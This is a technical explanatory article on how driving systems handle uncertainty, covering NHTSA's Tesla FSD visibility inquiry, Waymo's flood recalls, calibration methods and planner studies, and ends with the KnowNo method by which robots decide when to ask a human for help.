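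A supervising driver can see fog but still needs a warning, because the driver can't tell which objects the software has stopped detecting. A car ahead may be faintly visible through the windscreen but missing from the object list, and as long as FSD keeps driving smoothly, the driver has little reason to suspect it. NHTSA accordingly defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which is narrower than a failure to perceive the road.

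Drivers' expectations of the system also matter. NHTSA has asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including one that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had earlier questioned the company about its announcement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Drivers can also fail to supervise the system at all. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two officers, its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Nobody has shown that poor visibility played a part.

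Tesla has changed the degradation detection system at least once. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024, and it began developing an update the next day. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update, if the cars had had it, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. This implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

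The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. The crashes show that the failure happens, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and comparing FSD with human drivers would also require their crash rate in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

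### What NHTSA asked Tesla, and what is public

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, makes 24 requests. Several ask how long FSD takes to detect the loss of visibility after an obscured stretch comes into view, how long it then takes to determine whether to stay engaged, and how long before it alerts the driver and hands over control. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise.

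The letter names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained, where Tesla set the threshold, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses resulted. These questions suggest that the detector is a trained classifier that raises an alarm when its output passes the threshold, though Tesla has not published its design.

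A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road can hear a chime but may well miss a yellow message on a screen. NHTSA also asked Tesla why the alert was changed and whether it had studied the effect on drivers' ability to intervene.

The request that has drawn the most attention is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over in the earlier phase of the inquiry. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and NHTSA describes the document as relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things that cameras miss. The title fits that reading but is poor evidence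 for it, and the contents are not public.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained in messages to Electrek's editor why the company had dropped radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. The editor replied that suitable radars were already available. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

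Tesla also claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA mentions this claim in the form that closed the preliminary phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that processing would wash out, but it would not recover light that dust or fog has scattered before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in the crashes.

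Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those for the radar document and the crash data. The August deadline still applied to the requests about the softened alert and the detector's error counts. No public version of the answers appears to exist, and there may never be one. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction. After the Fairfield crash, Digital Trends still described the inquiry as under way.

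### Why a blinded camera can produce a confident answer

Without Tesla's data, outsiders can't say exactly why its detector failed. But general properties of neural networks make the failure unsurprising.

The simplest reason the cameras did not report being blinded is that a detector attaches confidence only to the objects it reports. If fog hides a stopped lorry, the detector draws no box around it, so there is no low score that could make the planner cautious. The object list is the same as it would be for an empty road.

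When a network does report something, the score can be high even if the image looks like nothing in its training data. Take a classifier with two types. If the raw score of the first exceeds that of the second by a gap g, softmax gives the first type a confidence of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

In many image networks, each raw score is a weighted sum of the pixel values as long as the image changes only within certain limits. If a change in lighting triples the pixel values, the gap between two scores can therefore roughly triple. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. This calculation doesn't measure how far the image is from the training images. Real glare doesn't multiply all pixels equally, and pixel values have a maximum, so confidence may also fall, but engineers can't count on that.

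Temperature scaling, the 2017 repair by Guo and colleagues, doesn't solve this. With T, the temperature, as the divisor, its formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Engineers choose the T that minimises the average of −log p for the correct labels on the held-out images. Because T is a single number fitted to one set of images, it corrects for the network's average overconfidence on images of that kind.

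In an invented example, the classifier produces a gap of 3 on clear days, which gives a confidence of 0.95, but it is right 88% of the time. Setting the temperature T to 1.5 reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, so the classifier is calibrated. In fog the original gap is still 3 and the confidence is still 0.88, but the classifier is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the confidence to 0.60 would require a T of about 7.4, and the classifier would then also report 0.60 on clear days, when it is right 88% of the time. No single temperature suits both conditions, and the software would have to recognise fog before it could choose between two temperatures.

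Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this at scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They corrupted test images with effects such as blur, noise and fog at five levels of severity and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. With every method, accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images and under slight corruption, but other methods overtook it as the corruption became more severe. Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose outputs the software averages, did best on most measures. The networks tend to give similar outputs on familiar images and often give different ones on unfamiliar images, which lowers the average confidence. Five networks were often enough, although running five instead of one adds considerably to the load on a car's computer.

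*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found in 2021 that calibration deteriorated less under distribution shift in the newest network designs than in earlier ones. Fog may also worsen the problem of disputed labels that Tao and colleagues studied, since people will often disagree about what a blurred shape is.

Another approach is to measure how unfamiliar an image is, separately from the choice of label. Softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores, and one common method recovers it by computing

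S = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the earlier pedestrian example give S = 2.4. The scores of −4.0, −5.0 and −5.9, which led to the same confidence of 0.66, give S = −3.6. If nearly all training images have an S above 0, the software can treat the second image as unfamiliar. This method works only if unfamiliar images produce small raw scores, but the glare calculation shows that they can produce large ones. Where the detector has found no object, there are no object scores to use, so the software has to assess the whole image or a region of it.

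### How a second sensor or an error model can help

A different kind of sensor can reveal an error because it fails for different reasons. Fog droplets scatter visible light, but a car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical droplet, and mostly pass through. Radar also works in the dark and isn't dazzled by sunlight.

Suppose that in fog a car's lane is blocked in 1 out of 100 situations. The camera network detects 70% of the obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of clear situations. When it reports a clear lane, the chance that the lane is blocked anyway is

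0.01 × 0.30 / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.3%

Now add a radar that detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false echo in 5% of clear situations. If the radar reports an obstacle while the camera reports none, the chance becomes

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 5%

The disagreement makes an obstacle about 17 times as likely, regardless of the camera network's confidence in its answer. This justifies slowing down and alerting the driver, but hardly an emergency stop, since 19 out of 20 such alarms would be false. If a better radar gave false echoes in only 0.5% of clear situations, the chance of a real obstacle would rise to 36%.

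These figures are invented, but they show how the dispute over Tesla's radar depends on the radar's precision. Musk's objection is much stronger against a radar with many false echoes than against a precise one. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors err independently. If spray from the lorry ahead both hides it from the camera and weakens its radar echo, the second sensor adds less than calculated.

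A robot can also learn to predict its own errors. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to predict from the camera image alone when a small drone's vision system would fail. In *IVOA* (2019), Rabiee and Biswas applied a related method to a ground robot that judged distance with a pair of cameras. The robot carried a depth sensor while it gathered training data. The software compared the sensor's readings with the cameras' estimates, marked the image regions where the cameras had been wrong, and trained a network to recognise such regions. The robot could then use the network without the depth sensor.

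An error model can help even when the detector's confidence scores don't vary. Imagine 1,000 foggy images in which a detector reports a clear road with confidence above 0.95, and is wrong in 80. The scores give no way to pick out the 80. Suppose an error model flags 150 images, including 60 of the errors. The detector's error rate is then 40% in the flagged images and about 2.4% in the remaining 850. A car that slowed down only for flagged images would do so for three quarters of the errors and drive normally for 85% of the images.

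The error model is also a neural network, and it learns from failures that a person or another sensor has identified. Dust that never appeared in its training data can make it fail, just like the detector. That makes NHTSA's question about how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used more important than it may seem. Tesla has also admitted trouble labelling its crashes uniformly, which is a bad sign because the company can't train the model on failures it doesn't find.

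### Braking for nothing

A system can also react to dangers that aren't there. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly on open roads, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cited 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints itself and counted about 25,900 from all sources after removing duplicates, but it identified no collisions.

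In a typical complaint, a car travelling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The reports concerned FSD, Autopilot and the cars' adaptive cruise control, but not automatic emergency braking, which is a separate function. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

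NHTSA judged that the gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them had not shrunk enough to lead to a collision, and a rough calculation supports this for most traffic. If a car slows by 15 mph in 2 seconds and the driver behind doesn't react for 3 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver keeping a two-second distance starts 63 metres back. A driver half a second behind starts only 16 metres back and would come very close to hitting the car.

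In its closing form, NHTSA also found that some of the pattern in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras only in mid-2021. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have reduced them. The evidence is weak, because complaints also rose and fell with recalls and press coverage. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although owners may also have grown used to the behaviour or stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

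False braking can be more dangerous in other vehicles. NHTSA is investigating Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that their automatic emergency brakes activated with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

### Where to set the alarm

A detector of poor visibility has the same trade-off. Suppose the cameras are blinded in 1 minute out of 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million minutes of driving, it gives 99 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. A driver who hears a chime about every 100 minutes, almost always for no reason, will learn to ignore it. If engineers raise the threshold until only 100 warnings are false, the detector may miss 30 of the 100 blinded minutes.

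Tesla may have softened its alert to spare drivers this nuisance, but its reasons are not public. NHTSA evidently suspects a trade-off in the system between false and missed detections. It asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting increase in missed detections.

Besides sounding an alarm, a car can slow down as its view shortens, so that it can still stop within the distance it sees. If a system needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², a clear view of 50 metres allows about 52 mph. If safety depends on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, the same view allows only about 32 mph. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distances at which FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and a rule of this kind would require those figures. Slowing unnecessarily from 65 to 52 mph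 would annoy the driver, but if the car did it gradually, it would carry little of the risk of a sudden stop.

Before cars go on sale, regulators could test whether they detect when a camera is blinded. NHTSA has proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a new standard for automatic emergency braking. The proposal includes procedures for verifying that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. But a camera pointed at the low sun hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so a test that only disconnected a sensor would not show whether the car detects glare.

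## Wrong confidence and wrong manoeuvres on flooded roads and in simulation

A car can detect a danger and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo gave this account in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with NHTSA. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas.

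Waymo recalled 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It said that on faster roads the systems tended to slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Unlike in the Tesla crashes, where the cameras' blindness went undetected, the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank on the recall form.

### Keeping the cars away from water

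On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. This first remedy in effect narrowed the operational design domain, but it didn't change how a car reacts to water. In the recall report, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy.

With such restrictions, the car doesn't need to judge the depth of floodwater, but they depend on someone foreseeing the flood. In Atlanta on 20 May, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo got stuck, and the water rose almost to the top of its wheel wells. Waymo told WSB-TV that the car had met a flooded road and stopped (*Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta after ride gets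 stuck*, 2026), but a car that stops in rising water is still in danger. The flood came before any official flash flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

In *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger elsewhere in the city described a worse failure to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Her car tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and got stuck again. If her account is right, the car either failed to detect the water or judged it harmless. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding without bad weather, such as from a burst water main.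 Weather controls would not help in that case.

Waymo suspended service in six US cities after that week's storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It reopened in Atlanta a week later and said only one car there had needed recovery.

Waymo's cars had trouble again in San Francisco on 18 November, when a storm brought the city centre its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, but the mayor counted at least five of its cars immobilised in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stood in a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's staff remotely moved it to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026)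 described cars blocking junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day, and again on 23 November before more storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company does not appear to have announced a final remedy by then, seven months after the car was swept away.

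### When a car should stop for water

Whether a car should stop for water depends on the probability of harm and on how bad it would be to stop needlessly or to drive on when it should have stopped. The same was true of the Cruise taxi's decision to pull over. A car would be useless in rain if it stopped for all water, but if it never stopped, it would eventually drive into water deep enough to disable it.

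Let p be the probability that the water is too deep to cross. If driving through shallow water costs nothing, the average cost of driving on is p times the cost of entering deep water. Stopping has the same cost at any depth, since it delays passengers, blocks the lane and may lead to a collision from behind. The car should therefore stop when

p × cost of entering > cost of stopping

Dividing both sides by the cost of entering gives the threshold probability, p*, above which the car should stop:

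p* = cost of stopping / cost of entering

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping causes a loss of 10 units and entering deep water causes a loss of 1,000. The car should then stop whenever the probability of deep water is above 10/1,000, or 1%. If the true probability is 5%, the average loss from driving on is 50 units, so the car should stop. But if its software reports 0.5%, the average loss from driving on appears to be only 5 units, so the car continues. Each time it makes this mistake, it loses an average of 40 units more than if it had stopped.

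The same relative error is often harmless. If a car stops when it estimates the risk at more than 1%, but understates every risk tenfold, it makes the wrong choice only when the true risk is between 1% and 10%. At a true risk of 30% it estimates 3% and still stops, and at 0.5% it estimates 0.05% and correctly drives on.

An ordinary calibration test could easily miss an error that matters. The difference between 5% and 0.5% is only 4.5 percentage points, and expected calibration error averages such differences over all cases, most of which have nothing to do with floods. Checking such small probabilities directly takes more flood encounters than most cars will have. To be 95% sure that a risk is below 1%, engineers need about 300 encounters that all turn out harmless, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

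Waymo has not disclosed how its car weighed the risk. The car may have estimated too low a probability, or the software might have set too high a penalty for stopping. If the penalty for stopping on a fast road were 100 units, the threshold would be 10%, and a car that correctly estimated the risk at 5% would drive on. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways" (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). That is consistent with a high penalty for stopping, since a stationary car is in more danger where traffic is fast. It is also consistent with a fixed rule that told the car to slow down without calculating any probability. Better calibration would help only if the car's probability estimate was wrong.

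Engineers can compensate for falsely low probabilities by lowering the threshold, but then the car stops for more harmless water. In early May a Waymo blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. One such stop is a nuisance, but during a storm many cars may stop at once on streets that ambulances need, so stopping can do the most harm when deep water is most likely.

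### Why slowing down may gain little

Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many hazards. If a person at the kerb might step out, a car that slows from 40 to 20 mph cuts its braking distance from about 23 metres to 6, assuming it brakes at 7 m/s². If it still can't avoid a collision, it hits with a quarter of the energy.

In deep water, by contrast, much of the harm doesn't depend on the car's speed. A two-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres floats once the water is about 25 centimetres above the underside, as long as little water gets in. Its tyres then lose their grip, and a current can carry it away whether it entered at 10 mph or 40 mph.

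To compare the three manoeuvres, let r be the share of the harm that slowing prevents. The average cost of slowing and continuing is

cost of slowing + p × (1 − r) × cost of entering

Suppose the true risk is still 5%, the other losses are unchanged, and slowing down adds a loss of 2 units. For a hazard where slowing prevents 90% of the harm, the expected loss is 2 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 7 units, compared with 10 for stopping and 50 for driving on at full speed. In deep water, slowing might prevent only 10% of the harm, so the expected loss is 2 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 47 units, nearly as much as for driving on at full speed.

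Slowing can still help by giving the car time to look more closely. A car covers the last 60 metres before the water in 3.4 seconds at 40 mph and in 9 seconds at 15 mph. In that time it might see a submerged kerb or watch another vehicle go through. The extra time helps only if the car will stop when it still can't tell how deep the water is.

### Passing uncertainty to a planner

In a simulator, researchers can change the confidence attached to a planner's inputs and run the same scene again to see which behaviour the change causes. Outsiders can't do this with Waymo's software for the April flood. None of the 2026 studies described here used Waymo's software or a flooded road, so they show how some kinds of planner react to wrong confidence, but not how often deployed cars make such mistakes.

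Shah and colleagues tested their planner on nuPlan in closed loop, where the simulated car's choices affect what happens next. Open-loop tests return the car to its recorded position at every step, so a bad choice can't cause problems later. The planner received forecasts from one of three sources: HAICU, which can use type probabilities; Trajectron++; or a simple rule that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. An overall score combined progress, comfort and safety.

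With 8-second forecasts, the planner scored 0.79 using HAICU, 0.72 using the constant-velocity rule and 0.55 using Trajectron++. It did best with HAICU even though HAICU's forecasts were the least accurate. The best of HAICU's five forecasts missed the true path by 5.7 metres on average, compared with 4.7 for Trajectron++ and 3.9 for the constant-velocity rule. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for a planner that avoids a forecast's whole spread, a realistic spread matters more than an accurate centre.

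The result is weaker evidence for calibration than it seems, because HAICU did best on a measure of how much probability a forecast gives the actual path, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. On expected calibration error, HAICU and Trajectron++ tied at 0.13 and the simple rule had 0.14. HAICU's lead over the simple rule in the driving score is also little more than one standard error. Its lead over Trajectron++ is much clearer, but HAICU had no type probabilities to use on nuPlan, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of passing them to a planner.

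The researchers then varied the certainty of the planner's inputs by multiplying the variance of every forecast (the square of its spread) by factors from one quarter to five. With HAICU, the score was 0.73 for unchanged forecasts, 0.77 when they cut the variance to a third and 0.64 when they multiplied it by five. The car made more progress with narrower forecasts, but its time to collision, assuming everyone kept going, fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Doubling the variance also reduced that time, to 1.8 seconds. These times have standard errors of around 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, so they don't support a precise conclusion, but they give engineers a reason not to assume that adding uncertainty always makes a car safer.

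### The robot that froze and the robot that sped up

A second experiment tested that assumption more directly. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot travelling 36 metres along a corridor while pedestrians walked past it and across its path. The robot's top speed was 1 metre per second, about walking pace.

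Twenty times a second, the robot's planner samples 400 slightly different sequences of commands for the next two seconds and estimates each one's probability of causing a collision. It rejects sequences above a risk limit, averages the rest with more weight on those that score better, and carries out only the first command of the result before starting again. The risk estimate combines uncertainty about where the pedestrians will be with uncertainty about where the robot itself is. The corridor had no landmarks, so the robot relied heavily on counting its wheel turns, and its position estimate drifted.

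The researchers set each of the two uncertainty estimates either too low (overconfident) or too high (underconfident), and ran each combination at least 100 times. The results below are from the densest of three crowds.

| Doubt about pedestrians | Doubt about robot's position | Runs reaching the goal | Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Predicted collision risk | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
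| Too small | Too small | 88% | 47.3 | 0.80 | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 46.7 | 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 56.9 | 0.72 | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 47.1 | 0.80 | 0.76% | 4.8% |

The collision rate is the share of moments at which the robot was less than 0.8 metres from a person, which is the sum of the radii the researchers gave the robot and the person. All columns except the share of runs reaching the goal cover successful runs only. When both uncertainty estimates were too small, the robot was in collision about 50 times as often as predicted. A planner given such estimates can calculate a risk within its limit while the actual risk constantly exceeds it, much as the car in the flood example drives on at a reported risk of 0.5%.

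When only the estimated uncertainty about pedestrians was too large, the robot became slow and cautious. In the middle crowd it took 62.6 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 46.4 seconds when both uncertainty estimates were too small. Serfling and colleagues identify this as the "freezing robot" problem, known from earlier research on crowds. The forecasts of where pedestrians will go spread so widely that every way forward appears too dangerous, so the robot stops or creeps even though people could easily walk around it. In this experiment the robot never froze permanently, and it reached the goal in at least 95% of runs in every crowd. A robotaxi that behaved this way at a busy junction would hold up the traffic behind it.

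When both uncertainty estimates were too large, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, its predicted risk halved, and the share of runs reaching the goal fell from 95% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to probability dilution. When a forecast spreads over a large enough area, the person's probability of being in any one spot becomes small, including the spot where the robot is heading.

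A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the forecast is centred exactly on the robot's future position, and that the planner predicts a collision if the two are within 0.4 metres of each other both lengthways and sideways. If the doubt follows a bell curve with standard deviation s in each direction, the probability of a collision is

P = [2Φ(0.4/s) − 1]²

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. With s at 0.2 metres, P is 91%. With s at 1.2 metres it is 6.8%, and a planner with a limit of 5% would still reject the path. Now add the same doubt about the robot's own position. The two combine to √(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7 metres, P falls to 3.5%, and the planner accepts a path aimed straight at the person's most likely position. The planner knows less than before but calculates a lower risk.

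Dilution probably doesn't explain everything in the table. When the uncertainty about pedestrians was too low, successful runs also fell from 88% to 47% if the uncertainty about the robot's position was too high. The researchers raised the position uncertainty by changing the noise settings of the program that locates the robot, which can also change the position estimates themselves. Those estimates may therefore have been less accurate.

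The predicted risk was also too low in all four combinations, even where the inputs were underconfident. This may be partly because the planner, by the paper's definitions, checks a square 0.8 metres wide, while the collision count uses a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, which has about three times the area. The paper also gives the risk limit as 5% in one formula and 95% in another. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they affect all four combinations equally, so they don't explain why the robot behaved so differently across them.

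Serfling and colleagues chose artificial errors because real perception failures would have made the cause hard to isolate. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when fog hides several people at once. A car at 40 mph also has much less time to correct a mistake than a robot at walking pace. The researchers plan to test the planner on physical robots and to adjust its uncertainty while it runs.

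### Adjusting uncertainty to the ground ahead

Multiplying every uncertainty estimate by the same factor can't correct a robot that is overconfident in some places and underconfident in others. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) addresses this problem for uncertainty about the robot's own movement. A car's model of its motion may be accurate on dry tarmac and badly wrong on ice, where the same steering and braking produce a wide range of results.

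They start from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Here the set is a region that should contain the robot's next position. The standard method guarantees the rate only on average, so the regions can contain the robot's position 90% of the time overall but much less often on ice. Similarly, a detector can be calibrated overall but overconfident about children.

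Marques and Berenson's method groups past movements by camera image, speed and command. It then measures the model's errors in each group and sets the size of the uncertainty region to match. A planner can then avoid ground where it can't predict the robot's movement well. Because the groups depend on how the ground looks, not where it is, the robot can estimate the uncertainty on an icy road it hasn't driven before. They tested the method in simulation on a simple model of a moving body, and report safety and performance comparable to those of methods that need data from the test site.

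The guarantee requires that the new movements resemble the recorded ones, so the robot must have driven over some ice before. A closed test track can provide that data. Floods are harder, because muddy water 10 centimetres deep can look the same as water a metre deep. A group defined by appearance would contain both depths, so its rate would again be only an average.

### Which doubts are worth resolving

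Much of the uncertainty in a driving system makes no difference to what the car does. The system may be unable to tell whether an object on the far pavement is a bin or a postbox, but the car will drive past either one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* that a driving system should measure uncertainty by its effect on the plan. Even a fairly confident label for an object close to the car's path may lead to a bad decision.

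Their system, SIGMA, uses this idea to decide when a car should consult a large vision-language model on a remote computer. The model may recognise an unusual object that the car's own software can't identify, but it is too slow to consult all the time. SIGMA generates several plausible versions of the scene, varying what the uncertain objects are and where they are. It runs the planner on these versions and estimates how much the plan would improve if the true version were known. Chen and colleagues call this the expected planning gain. If the gain is too small to justify the delay, the car doesn't consult the large model. The car's own planner stays in control and uses any answer as guidance.

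In the CARLA driving simulator, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary requests as a system that asked at fixed intervals. It also raised the share of successful trips by more than 6% and shortened trips among moving obstacles by up to 26.2%. A fixed-interval system is easy to outperform, since its requests don't depend on the scene.

The flood example shows which doubts are worth resolving. Suppose the car could learn for certain whether the water is deep. It would then pay 10 units to stop if the water was deep and nothing if it was shallow, an average of p × 10. Without that knowledge it pays for whichever of driving on and stopping appears cheaper. The expected gain is the difference:

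gain = min(10, p × 1,000) − p × 10

The gain is largest at the 1% threshold, where it reaches 9.9 units. It is only about 0.1 units at a probability of 0.01%, because the car would drive on anyway and would almost always be right, and 1 unit at 90%, because the car would stop anyway. Resolving a small doubt near the threshold can therefore bring a larger gain than resolving a large one far from it.

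The formula uses the car's own probability, so if that probability is wrong, the calculated gain is wrong too. With a reported risk of 0.5%, the car calculates that knowing the depth would save about 5 units. The true risk is 5%, and the car is about to drive on, with an average loss of 50 units, so knowing the depth would actually save 49.5. If the delay from asking counts as a loss of 6 units, the car won't ask. SIGMA can fail in a similar way if none of the versions of the scene it generates is the true one. A system that decides when to ask a larger model or a human for help therefore still needs a reasonable estimate of the danger before it asks.

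## Robots that ask a human when they are unsure

A robot that can ask a person for help needs a rule for when to do so. It will make avoidable mistakes if it asks too rarely, and save the person little or no work if it asks too often. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe KnowNo, a method that lets the user choose in advance how often the robot may fail. They tested it on robot arms and a kitchen robot that take instructions in ordinary language.

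Driverless taxis also send questions to people, on a far larger scale. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly. In Austin about three weeks later, a staff member gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

In Ren and colleagues' example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot plans with a large language model, a network trained to predict text.

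The software gives the model a written list of the objects present, the instruction and some examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model for the letter of the correct option and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as the confidence in that option.

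The researchers scored the letters rather than whole sentences because a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one, whatever it means. On instructions with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time when they scored whole sentences, and in 79% of cases when they scored letters.

The model's confidences may be badly calibrated, and KnowNo doesn't correct them. It uses conformal prediction to find out how low the model's confidence in the correct option tends to go. Marques and Berenson used the same technique to draw a region around a robot's next position, whereas here the set consists of actions. Engineers collect N calibration cases, mark the correct option in each, and compute a score for every case:

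κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th case, yᵢ is its correct option and f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's confidence in that option. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little confidence. The user chooses ε, the acceptable failure rate. The threshold q̂ is then the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case x, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is high enough:

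C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

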